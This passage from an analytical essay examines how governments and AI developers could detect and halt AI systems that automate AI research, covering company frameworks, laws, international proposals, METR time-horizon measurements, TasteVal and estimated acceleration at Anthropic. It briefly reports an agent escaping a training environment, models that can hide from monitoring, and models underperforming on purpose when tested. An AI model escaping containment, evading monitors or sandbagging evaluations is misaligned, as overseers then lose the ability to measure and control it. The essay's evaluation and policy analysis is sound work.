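| Anthropic, automated research | Delay only in two competitive scenarios | Security projects, logging and tests of Claude's behaviour | Risk report with outside review |
| OpenAI, High self-improvement | None | Security controls at the High standard | None specific to this level |
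| OpenAI, Critical self-improvement | Halt until it has specified safeguards | Critical standard, not yet written in the 2025 framework | None specific to this level |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration and automation | No release or large-scale internal use without an approved safety case | RAND level 3 or 4 recommended | Aims to inform governments of serious unmitigated risks |

### What the law adds

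No law in force in the United States or the European Union automatically requires a developer to stop when a model can automate AI research. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, or pay a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, but each developer writes its own framework and can change it.

To comply with the California law, OpenAI uses its *Frontier Governance Framework*, in which it promises not to deploy a model whose remaining risks are too high. Self-improvement is treated there as part of a wider category, loss of control, whose top tier is a model that outperforms the best human experts on most complex projects and can hide from monitoring. OpenAI's explicit promise to halt development is in a separate document, the Preparedness Framework, which it uses for its own approach, including practices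 that go beyond what the law requires. A prosecutor could therefore find it difficult to enforce the halt. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic also has a separate compliance framework.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. The European Commission can restrict a model's availability or have it withdrawn from the market. These powers are useful against a dangerous product, but a developer can do AI research with a model it never sells. Crossing a research threshold also does not trigger these powers automatically.

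American legislators have discussed going further. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), an article republished by the Office of Rep. Lieu, reported in August that legislators were stepping up efforts to introduce an "AI Kill Switch" bill.

### Proposals that treat the ability as a prohibition

Some campaigners and researchers want governments to ban automated AI research outright. The best-known international statement came from a March 2024 meeting in Beijing, part of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). Its signatories, including Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao, proposed several red lines, one of which was that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance".

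This wording concerns human control, not speed, so a company whose staff approved every experiment could comply even if AI made research ten times as fast. The signatories also wanted governments to register models and training runs above certain compute or capability thresholds, but they did not set a compute limit or describe raising one in stages.

*A Narrow Path*, a 2024 plan by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, goes further. It aims to prevent anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. It would ban AI systems that improve other AI systems, require licences for advanced AI development, and limit computing power. The ban would apply whatever the compute limit is, so it isn't a test that developers must pass before the limit goes up.

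The 2025 draft agreement by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute relies most heavily on compute limits. Its cap of 10^24 FLOP and its restrictions on algorithmic research are meant to prevent anyone from building a model that can automate research, so nobody has to test for that ability. The draft doesn't link the prohibition to staged increases in compute either.

None of the three proposals therefore contains the rule examined here. It is an inference from separate parts: the gates in *Rolling Thresholds for AGI Scaling Regulation*, the relaxation conditions that Finke describes, the research thresholds in company frameworks, and the red lines in these plans. The parts fit together reasonably well, but no government or company has proposed this exact combination.

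The combination is also weaker than the outright bans in one respect, because staged escalation lets developers approach the dangerous ability and relies on reviewers to notice when they reach it. Scher and colleagues would set the limit well below that point, but this would block many models that couldn't do much research.

### The calls for a coordinated slowdown

In 2026, developers began asking for common limits. In June, Anthropic called for preparations for a coordinated slowdown, and in the autumn its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote an essay on pacing AI development. Preparing for a slowdown does not commit a developer to slow down on a particular finding. The version of Anthropic's policy that took effect in July still made its promises to delay depend on competitors.

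OpenAI has moved in a similar direction. Its *Our principles* says the company expects periods when developers and governments will have to solve serious safety problems together before it proceeds. On 30 November, in *People must remain in control of the future*, its chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

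*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) describes a proposal that would require developers to show they had enough safeguards before passing each capability threshold. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew. The first threshold would depend on whether people could still monitor what models were doing.

The steps would be measured in capability instead of compute. OpenAI suggests using perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, had proposed the idea a week earlier.

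Altman and Brockman don't specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. They propose no finding that would stop the increases altogether. They do argue for shared rules, saying that cautious companies would otherwise fall behind, which is the same reason Anthropic gave for dropping its pause. They add that OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, "at a real competitive cost", after an agent escaped from a training environment.

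Two leading developers now say they would find it easier to stop together than alone. This makes an international stop more plausible than it was when companies presented their own frameworks as enough. Their statements are weaker evidence that they would accept a particular stop, since a company can support shared limits in general and still object to every specific one.

### From a company's trigger to an international stop

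Someone other than the developer would have to decide whether a model had crossed the threshold. The LessWrong critique *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* proposes that OpenAI halt when a model's METR time horizon passes two months, with an independent body doing the evaluation. A number like this leaves less room for argument than "superhuman research scientist", but it is reliable only if the test behind it is.

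An international body would also need a rule for cases of doubt. OpenAI treated Astra as possibly Critical because it couldn't rule the capability out. Under the same approach, the compute ceiling could not be raised unless the developer showed that its model was below the threshold. This would give earlier warning but more false alarms, because research ability gets harder to rule out as models improve. Anthropic found this with Claude Opus 4.6.

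The states in the agreement would have to decide which developers the stop applies to. Freezing only the developer that crossed the threshold would let its rivals train larger models and cross it as well. Freezing every developer would prevent this, but the leading developer would keep the model that triggered the stop and could use it to find better algorithms. Competitors without such a model could no longer catch up by using more compute.

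A universal freeze could therefore reward the company that crossed first. That company might want reviewers to find that it had crossed, the opposite of the incentive that worried Anthropic. To prevent this, the stop would have to restrict what the company does with its existing model as well as the size of its next one. Governments would need to write these duties into national law, because a treaty binds states rather than the companies that train the models.

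Agreeing on the conditions for lifting the stop may be the hardest part. A safety case from the developer can't be enough, because the compute ceiling would then become another checkpoint that developers could pass by making one. The stop also can't lapse when a rival catches up, as one of Anthropic's promised delays would.

Based on the break-even arithmetic, regulators could keep the stop in place until reviewers show that they can finish a review before better algorithms add the equivalent of a full compute step. Reviewers would have to keep this up for long enough to rule out a temporary lull in algorithmic progress. If algorithms were improving at twice the working baseline rate, a six-month review would be too slow and the stop would remain. Regulators would also need to allow for improvements that don't show up until runs are larger than the cap permits.

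The agreement would also have to settle what happens if its members can't agree that the condition has been met. If the increases resume by default, any state that wants them can delay the decision. If the stop continues by default, a state that is behind can hold everyone at the current limit, which gives the leading state a reason to leave the agreement.

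## Testing a model for research ability

To enforce a stop, someone has to decide that a model has crossed the threshold, preferably before the developer uses it for research. After that, the model would already be speeding up research by the time anyone saw evidence that it could. Reviewers at a gate would therefore give the model research tasks and compare its results with those of human experts.

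Tests of research ability measure engineering skills well. But they have become less informative just as their results have started to matter, because models now pass most of the tests that anyone can afford to build. The skills that models may still lack, such as choosing which problem to work on, are also the hardest to score.

### Research tasks with a score

RE-Bench, a research-engineering test that Wijk and colleagues at METR published in November 2024, has seven open-ended machine learning tasks. In one, the participant makes a program for graphics chips run as fast as possible. In another, the participant uses small experiments to predict the best settings for a training run that is too large to try.

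RE-Bench gives a score of 0 to a weak starting solution and 1 to a strong solution prepared in advance. Scores can go above 1, so a task is still useful after a model matches the prepared solution. For comparison, 61 human experts made 71 attempts, usually of eight hours each.

The results depended heavily on the time allowed. With two hours, the best AI agents scored about four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were narrowly ahead, and with 32 hours spread over several attempts, they scored about twice as high as the agents. A reviewer who ran only the two-hour version would have wrongly concluded that the agents were also better at longer projects.

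Two other OpenAI benchmarks test related skills. MLE-bench (2024) uses 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a site where people compete to build accurate models, and measures how often an AI would have won a medal. The best system at launch would have won one in about 17% of the competitions. PaperBench (2025) tests how well an AI can reproduce 20 machine learning papers from scratch, using more than 8,000 grading criteria. The best early score was about 21%.

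Models can now complete much longer tasks than these. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents can complete software projects that would take experts days or weeks, as long as progress takes little effort to verify. In MirrorCode, for example, agents recreate complex programs without seeing the original code. METR found agents much weaker at strategic judgement.

### How a time horizon is estimated

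Scores on RE-Bench and PaperBench are hard to compare. METR's 50% time horizon puts results on a common scale. It is the length of task, measured by how long a person takes, that a model completes half the time. The human time indicates how difficult the task is, and an agent that succeeds usually finishes several times faster.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. For some tasks it relies on an expert's estimate instead. It then runs the AI agent six times on each task, checks the runs for cheating, and fits a logistic curve to the results. The curve can be written as

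p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

where p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, h is the 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half. Suppose h is 16 hours and β is 1. The model then succeeds on 80% of 4-hour tasks, 50% of 16-hour tasks and 20% of 64-hour tasks. Its 80% time horizon is only 4 hours.

These percentages are averages over very different tasks. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A reviewer would need to know both which tasks a model can do and how long those tasks take people.

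Human time is also an imperfect measure of how hard a task is for AI. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-estimated the horizons using 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Difficulty for AI barely rose between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, but rose steadily outside that range. Increasing a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller improvement than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

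METR's calculation treats the human times as exact. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) drops that assumption. The horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons themselves by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

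This matters because a rule that stops escalation at a particular horizon depends on the level, not the trend. At the most recent doubling time of about 3.6 months, a factor of 2.3 equals more than four months of progress. ErnestScribbler also couldn't test whether METR had assigned stronger people to the harder tasks, which could affect the trend as well.

### Running out of hard tasks

To find the point where a model fails half the time, METR needs enough tasks that the model fails. METR's *February 2026 progress report* noted that the tasks used to measure the original time horizons mostly took people eight hours or less. METR had just introduced a larger set, but Claude Opus 4.6 was soon solving some of its hardest tasks.

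METR estimated that model's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, explained that the task set had few very long tasks, and that the human completion times for those were more often guesses. Cotra still thought the result showed real progress. In January, Cotra predicted a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March that seemed much too conservative. The newsletter Understanding AI quotes a more cautious comment from METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

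In March 2026, METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. When METR added the model to its public chart in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the existing tasks. Beyond that point, there were too few tasks to show where the model's success rate fell to half.

The upper end of that interval is 6.5 times the lower end, which is almost ten months of progress with horizons doubling every 3.6 months. The best available horizon would grow only about 3.2-fold during a six-month review, so the test could not reliably distinguish a model submitted at the start of the review from one submitted at the end.

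*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* gives an even higher estimate for Mythos Preview. It projects forward from Opus 4.6 to get 87 hours, which is above METR's whole interval. It also cites Anthropic's own tests, in which the model completed two of three AI research tasks that would each take an expert more than 40 hours. That is impressive, but three tasks are far too few to settle the matter.

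The obvious remedy is to build longer tasks, but this is expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* reports that many academics were shocked when GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, cost about $100,000 in 2024. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) price expert time at $119 an hour in *TasteVal*, a newer test of research skill. At that rate, one attempt at a month-long task (160 working hours) would cost about $19,000, and two attempts at each of 100 such tasks would cost about $3.8 million, not counting the cost of designing them. The tasks would also have to be ready before the review began, since a single human attempt would use up a month of the review.

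### METR's update of November 2026

On 20 November, METR published a new set of measurements in an update titled *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

The method still compares models with people on the same tasks. METR added tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than the original ones, along with more open-ended work. The longer tasks address the shortage of tasks at the top of the scale, though estimated human times are weaker evidence than measured ones. A month earlier, Fithian had recommended reading time horizons alongside diagnostic plots, especially as task sets came to include longer tasks. Kinniment and colleagues include robustness checks and an appendix of time-horizon diagnostics.

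Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report in The Information that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The same report puts the doubling time for task length at roughly 3.6 months. METR's original paper on the method, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, found a doubling every seven months, with signs of a recent speed-up. If the new rate continues, a 40-hour horizon at the start of a six-month review will grow to about 127 hours by the end.

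But models did poorly on the open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review. In one task, models designed new tests of AI ability, much as METR's own researchers do, and METR staff judged none of the designs useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

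However, the designs are getting better. Newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reach a rating METR calls "borderline above the bar", whereas models a year earlier were clearly below it. It is unclear how that rating fits with staff finding none of the designs useful, but perhaps the designs were competent and just not needed.

This kind of ability is harder to measure partly because nobody can check it automatically. A computer can confirm in seconds that a program runs faster, but when a model proposes a new research direction, experts have to read the proposal and may still disagree, and it may take months to find out whether the idea was good. Reinforcement learning is also limited by what can be checked automatically, so models have improved most on the work that is easiest to test. A test built only from such work will overstate how much models have improved overall.

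METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed the more creative tests and wasn't surprised that models did poorly on them. A regulator would find it harder to write a rule around a panel's opinion of a research design, because it doesn't provide a number to put in the rule as a time horizon in hours does.

### What developers use instead

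Models can now do tasks that would take a person a week, so the two-to-eight-hour tasks in Anthropic's 2025 policy can no longer rule out any level of research ability. According to *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, by the time of Opus 4.6 Anthropic was asking its own researchers whether Claude could fully replace an entry-level remote colleague, and they said it could not.

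Later system cards, the documents developers publish about a new model's abilities and risks, also estimate how much faster progress has become. Mowshowitz cites a factor of at least 1.5 from the card for Opus 5.5. This estimate measures a speedup that has already happened, so it can't replace a test of what a new model would do.

Before Anthropic released Opus 5.5 in September, the outside evaluator METR (2026) examined whether using the model would dramatically accelerate the company's research, and whether AI had already done so during the model's development. METR had access to the model for ten business days and used five tasks, including a constrained version of the NanoGPT training contest and a test of reasoning about conceptual arguments.

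Ten business days is enough for a basic check but leaves little room for problems. METR says that even an ordinary time-horizon evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks, because the software breaks, tasks need repairing and people have to examine suspected cheating. Anthropic could also review and edit METR's summary, and METR did not try to verify whether the model crossed any threshold in Anthropic's policy. At a gate, the tester would have to determine this and be free to publish its findings.

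OpenAI and Google have started measuring how well models do the companies' internal work. OpenAI reported in November that its models did worse on tasks set by employees than on METR's original ones. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) finds that, for the same models at 80% success, horizons based on METR's scale are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. In another comparison, Naam puts the 80% horizon of the best models in September at 26.7 hours on METR's scale, which is 133 times OpenAI's figure of about 12 minutes and 177 times Google's figure of about 9 minutes.

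This is a useful warning against assuming that a model with a 40-hour horizon can replace an employee for a week. But Naam converts scores on Epoch AI's capabilities index into METR horizons, so the comparison doesn't use direct measurements of the same models. An 80% horizon is also very sensitive to bad tasks. If more than a fifth of the tasks employees set were impossible, no model could reach 80% at any length. Naam discusses this objection, along with the possibility that Anthropic's models are far ahead.

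Internal work is useful evidence for a gate because it is actual research rather than a test. The drawback is that the developer gets most of this evidence only after letting employees use the model.

### Research judgement

Judgement deserves its own tests because it determines how useful the other skills are. A model that writes perfect code for the wrong experiment wastes time on scarce chips, and a thousand copies of it waste more.

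The most direct test so far is *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026), which asked models to choose the better proposal in 92 pairs of ideas for AI safety research. The best model agreed with expert labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans and 50% for guessing. With only 92 pairs, chance can move a score by about 10 percentage points either way, so the best model's result was barely distinguishable from guessing.

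A model might score near chance because the experts are wrong about some of the pairs. Jaffe and Sherburn point out that TASTE compares models with expert preferences, not with experimental results. A model with unusually good judgement could disagree with the experts and score badly. This explanation seems unlikely, but the test can't exclude it.

TasteVal avoids the problem by running the experiments. The model being tested decides what to try and interprets the results, while a fixed coding agent, based on Claude Opus 4.8, does all the programming, so the score depends mostly on the choice of experiments. The eight unpublished tasks cover areas such as selecting training data and fine-tuning models, and each attempt gets up to 40 hours of computing time on one H100 chip. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts to work under the same conditions and used the best human attempt at each task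 as the baseline.

The main measure is a compute multiplier:

compute multiplier = computing time the expert needs for a result ÷ computing time the model needs for the same result

If the expert needs 40 hours and the model needs 20, the multiplier is 2. Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37, so it used experiments more efficiently than the best human on a typical task. GPT-4 scored 0.03. Since December 2025 the best multiplier has doubled about every three months, compared with every 14 months before that.

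This result is worrying for anyone who expects experiments to be the bottleneck in automated research. A model that needs half as many chip-hours per discovery can make twice as many discoveries with the same chips, and a cap on training runs doesn't prevent that.

A second measure from the same experiment shows no acceleration. It scores the quality of the final result, regardless of how much computing time the model used, and it has doubled every 14.6 months throughout. Newer models mostly reach a good solution sooner, but they are improving much more slowly at finding solutions far better than the expert's.

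Jaffe and Sherburn also used an AI model to check 540 final submissions for original ideas, and none contained a major component that was new to the literature. The human submissions didn't either, so this doesn't show that people were more inventive. It may just be hard to invent something in 40 hours on one chip. Humans had better research habits in the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed. The strongest experts first measured how much results varied by chance, and later ignored improvements smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether a result was due to chance.

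Models are also still fairly poor at predicting the results of experiments, a skill that would let them skip many experiments. A simple way to predict a result is to guess that the score will be the same as the previous one. On 1,173 past experiments, models have closed about half the gap between the accuracy of that guess and the best accuracy that random variation allows. If the current trend continued, they would close 90% of the gap by about October 2030.

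TasteVal gives the model a problem and a way to measure success. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four tasks, the multiplier for Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The drop could be chance, because there were only four tasks. The comparison also puts the model at a disadvantage, because the experts could see the scoring method. Still, researchers at the frontier often have to invent their own measure of progress. Before that, they have to choose which problem to solve, and TasteVal doesn't test that choice.

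### From a score to a speed

A regulator wants to know whether a model would speed up research so much that the reviews couldn't keep up. At the working baseline, this happens when algorithmic research goes about 1.5 times as fast as before, but none of the tests measures that speedup directly.

If Opus 5.5's multiplier of 2.3 applied to frontier research, it would be equivalent to having 2.3 times the experiment compute. By Redwood Research's formula, that would make algorithmic research 2.3^0.45, or about 1.45, times as fast, which is almost exactly break-even. The ends of the multiplier's interval, 1.15 and 4.37, give speed-ups of 1.06 and 1.94 times. The test result is therefore compatible with both hardly any speed-up and one that would make a six-month review far too slow. The calculation also ignores the labour the model adds and assumes that results from one chip carry over to thousands.

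The parts of research that a test leaves out can matter more than the parts it includes. If coding takes half of a researcher's time and the rest of the job takes as long as before, even instant coding would only double the researcher's output. A perfect score on a coding benchmark is therefore weak evidence of how much a model would speed up research overall until someone also tests the model on the other half of the job.

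The tasks are also tidier than real work. METR lists 16 "messiness" factors that make work less like a clean test, and found that agents did worse on messier tasks. Jaffe and Sherburn rate their own tasks at 7.5 on this scale, against about 3.7 for METR's first set, but say that the factors their tasks lack are among the most important for frontier research. METR's human testers also usually know little about a task beforehand, so a two-hour task is one that takes two hours for a new hire or freelancer rather than for someone who already knows the project.

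Tests can also underestimate a model's ability. An average TasteVal attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282, while an attempt by a human expert cost $9,123, so a developer could buy 32 AI attempts for the price of one human attempt. It could also let the model think for longer. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 keep reasoning between experiments, its multiplier rose by an estimated 38% for 53% more money, although the uncertainty range included no gain. A model may also recognise that it is being tested, or underperform on purpose, so a low score does not prove that it lacks the ability.

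Developers can run far more copies of a model than any tester can afford. Mowshowitz quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford's rough estimate that AI companies can use their models with 10,000 times as much compute as members of the public. A thousand agents might try different approaches and keep the best one, or they might all have the same bad idea. Testing a single agent on a single chip can't show which would happen, so reviewers would need to run at least some tests with large teams of agents and a budget closer to the developer's.

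## Measuring acceleration inside a laboratory

Tests of research skill suggest what a model could do for a laboratory, but finding out whether AI is already speeding up research there requires examining how the staff work and how fast the laboratory's models improve. The best-documented case is Anthropic in 2026, when it surveyed its staff, measured how much code they wrote, published two risk reports and let METR study its internal data for eleven weeks. METR concluded that progress had roughly doubled. People still disagree about how much of that increase AI caused and when Anthropic crossed its own threshold.

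### Asking people how much AI helps

The easiest way to estimate researcher uplift is to ask researchers how much AI helps them. Engineers and researchers surveyed by METR (2026) said AI tools had multiplied the value of their work by a median of 1.4 to 2 and their speed by 3. One likely reason speed rose more than value is that people also use AI for tasks they wouldn't otherwise have bothered with. Looking back, the same people estimated that the gain in value was 1.3 times in March 2025 and 2 times in March 2026.

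Anthropic's staff have given higher figures. In an early survey, heavy users reported a median gain of 2x and a mean above 3x, which wunan didn't believe (*wunan's Shortform*). The median was 4x in March 2026. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that by October, staff voting with emoji in informal Slack polls put their average gain at about 12x.

Redwood Research says that a factor of 4, taken literally, would mean Anthropic would be just as well off if its technical staff lost all AI help but could fit four hours of work, including meetings and thinking, into every hour. Redwood considered that very unlikely.

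A randomised trial that METR ran in early 2025 gives good reason to distrust such answers. In the trial, 16 experienced developers worked through 246 tasks on open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI. Afterwards the developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them about 20% slower (METR, *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, 2026).

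METR began a second trial in August 2025, with more developers and newer tools, but by then the tools were too popular to test this way. Some developers didn't want to work without AI, and the trial missed tasks where developers expected AI to help most. Lower pay, at $50 an hour instead of $150, may have made this worse. METR (2026) therefore considers the new estimate a probable lower bound on the benefit to these developers. A regulator would find it even harder to run such a trial inside a frontier laboratory, since no company in a race is likely to make half its researchers work without AI for months.

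### What eight times as much code implies

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that each contributor merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Anthropic adds that the figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity rather than quality.

Kwa works out how much researcher uplift the figure implies. The simplest version assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI doesn't help with the other half:

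U = M^β

Here U is researcher uplift, M is the factor by which code output increased, and β is the share of their time researchers spent coding before AI. If M is 8 and β is 0.5, U is the square root of 8, or about 2.8.

This formula assumes that code can replace other research work to a moderate degree, but the answer barely changes without that assumption. If code is a poor substitute for other work, AI must have made coding about 23 times as fast, and researchers now spend only 17% of their time on it. If code is a good substitute, AI has made coding about 5 times as fast and they spend 83% of their time on it. Both cases produce 8 times as much code, and the uplift is 2.75 in the first and 2.91 in the second. (This is partly luck. The estimate happens to be least sensitive when output has risen about 7.4-fold.)

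The quality of the code matters more. AI may speed up unimportant code more than important code, which would lower Kwa's estimate to between 2.3 and 2.7. AI may also use more lines for the same function. In METR's first trial, developers wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code has become 1.83 times as long for the same function, real output has increased 4.4-fold and the uplift is about 2. Researchers may also be building convenient tools that do little for research.

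But AI probably also helps with work other than coding. If it made that work just 1.3 times as productive, the simple estimate would rise from 2.8 to 3.2. Kwa settles on about 2.5 from coding agents alone but notes that others at METR disagree.

Under Redwood Research's formula, an uplift of 2.5 makes algorithmic research about 1.65 times as fast and overall progress about 1.4 times as fast. That fits Anthropic's statement in April that AI was well short of doubling the pace of its progress. Algorithmic research at that speed would be slightly too fast for a six-month review at the working baseline, where the break-even is about 1.5. An uplift of 2 would keep it just under the limit. So the code count could have given a regulator grounds for concern by July 2026, four months before METR reported, but it couldn't have established whether the limit had been passed.

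### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR studied Anthropic's data from 12 August to 29 October 2026. The team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people and held about 15 interviews with staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens. Chan and Huamani (2026) point out in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that Anthropic had invited the evaluators in while preparing to sell shares to the public.

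Mowshowitz quotes METR as calling its access unprecedented. It included data on pre-training, reinforcement learning and the compute used for each, as well as benchmark scores for unreleased models, Anthropic's own analyses of the speed-up and forecasts for a future model. Brinsa reports that METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models themselves, and that Anthropic could turn down individual requests.

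One of the most useful pieces of information was the date each model became available to most Anthropic employees. A model can help build its successor from that day, even if the company never releases it. Outsiders who date progress by public launches will therefore notice a speed-up late and may miss some of the models that caused it.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. The team said it would not be surprised if the multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3.

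### How a slope becomes an acceleration

The main public evidence is Anthropic's internal version of the capabilities index, known as AECI. It covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, according to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on the method. The index uses item response theory, a technique from educational testing that estimates the difficulty of the questions and the ability of the students together. In its standard form, it assumes that

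expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − d)))

where C is a model's capability, d is a benchmark's difficulty and a is how sharply scores rise as models pass that difficulty. Because every benchmark has its own d, the method can compare models that took different tests.

The next step is to plot C against time and fit two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint. The acceleration is the later slope divided by the earlier one. In METR's main analysis, this ratio was 1.9 for Anthropic, with the break in October 2025. On LessWrong, dprkay (*dprkay's Shortform*, 2026) reads the later slope off METR's graph as about 29 points a year, which would make the earlier one about 15.

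That is a doubling of progress only if a point represents the same amount of progress everywhere on the scale, which is not guaranteed. The 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 reflects uncertainty in each model's score, but not in the scale or the choice of models. When METR changed its assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. Most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

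The comparison period could bias the ratio in either direction. AI was already helping somewhat between March 2024 and October 2025, so the acceleration relative to a period with little AI help could be larger than 1.9. But Anthropic had a fairly slow stretch before late 2025, which may make the later rise look steeper than it was.

For a compute gate, the important value of overall acceleration is lower than 2. If algorithms supply two thirds of progress, algorithmic research reaches break-even at the working baseline when overall acceleration is about 1.36. METR's central estimate is well above 1.36 and its lowest alternative is well below it, so the uncertainty affects the practical decision.

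### How much of it AI caused

METR could measure the speed-up in progress from Anthropic's records, but the records couldn't show how fast the company would have progressed without AI. Anthropic also hired people, changed its training methods and bought chips during the same period. Separating AI's effect from these other causes takes judgement, and METR was much less sure of this step than of the speed-up itself.

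It judged that factors other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI accounted for most of the increase, perhaps 80%. If AI caused 80% of a doubling, AI alone would have made progress 1.8 times as fast.

In the interviews, one researcher said people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor in the acceleration. A third favoured a non-AI factor that METR's report redacts, so readers can't assess it. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on how much of the acceleration came from AI.

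Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. METR could say when Anthropic had redacted something and whether a finding depended on the missing material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to withhold "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Cotra notes that the missing material includes METR's reasons for attributing most of the current speed-up to AI.

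Anthropic's explanation is plausible, because details of what makes research faster would help competitors speed up, which is part of the danger. But withholding those details leaves the public with the weaker half of the argument. METR acknowledged that readers have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

### From doubled progress to a tenfold uplift

If AI has doubled the overall pace, it must have sped up the researchers by much more. Cotra estimates how much in three steps.

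The first step is to separate algorithmic progress from growth in training compute. Training compute keeps growing at its old rate, so all the extra progress has to come from algorithms. If algorithms normally supply two thirds of progress, doubling the overall rate of progress requires them to improve 2.5 times as fast. If they supply half, they have to improve 3 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 times to allow for uncertainty about the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it.

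The second step is to separate labour from experiments. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, the required increase in labour is the square of the algorithmic speed-up, or 4 to 9 times.

Finally, Cotra accounts for easy ideas running out sooner. Keeping up a doubled pace for several months takes more help than reaching it did, which raises the estimate for October 2026 to perhaps 10.

The result is very sensitive to the acceleration at the start. The table applies the first two steps to METR's range, on the assumption that AI caused all of the speed-up:

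| Overall acceleration | Algorithmic speed-up needed | Researcher uplift needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.45 to 1.6 | 2.1 to 2.6 |
| 2 | 2.5 to 3 | 6 to 9 |
| 3 | 4 to 5 | 16 to 25 |

Cotra points out that 10 is surprisingly close to the 12 that Anthropic's staff gave in polls. This is weak support, because people have badly misjudged their own speed before.

The code count is harder to reconcile with a tenfold speed-up. If coding is half the job, a speed-up that large from coding alone would require 100 times as much code. Even if Anthropic's code output had doubled again by October, to 16 times the old level, researchers would also have to do about 6 times as much of everything else. That is hard to reconcile with models' weak results on tests of research judgement. Either AI helps with the rest of the job far more than those tests suggest, or something besides labour contributed to the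 speed-up.

### A single jump from a larger model

Anthropic's Mythos models are larger and more capable than its earlier Opus models. The company may have made one big jump by training a bigger model and then continued at its old pace. If so, a straight line fitted through the jump would look like an acceleration.

The public models alone can reasonably be read as showing a one-off jump, and Mowshowitz calls this a valid claim. That reading is much harder to defend once the unreleased models are included, because they continue along the steeper line. With these newer models, the estimated acceleration rose to 1.9, from about 1.7 in an earlier Anthropic system card. METR also thought the newer models made a lasting change more plausible than a one-off jump.

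There may have been both a jump at Mythos and faster progress afterwards. When dprkay refitted METR's graph with a jump at Mythos and a new slope after it, the later slope was still 1.63 times the earlier one. Allowing ten weeks for the new model to affect research raised the ratio to 1.69. These are one commenter's fits to a handful of points with large error bars, but they suggest that a jump explains only part of the change. dprkay guesses that the acceleration was about 1.5 for much of 2026 and reached 2 only recently.

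### More compute

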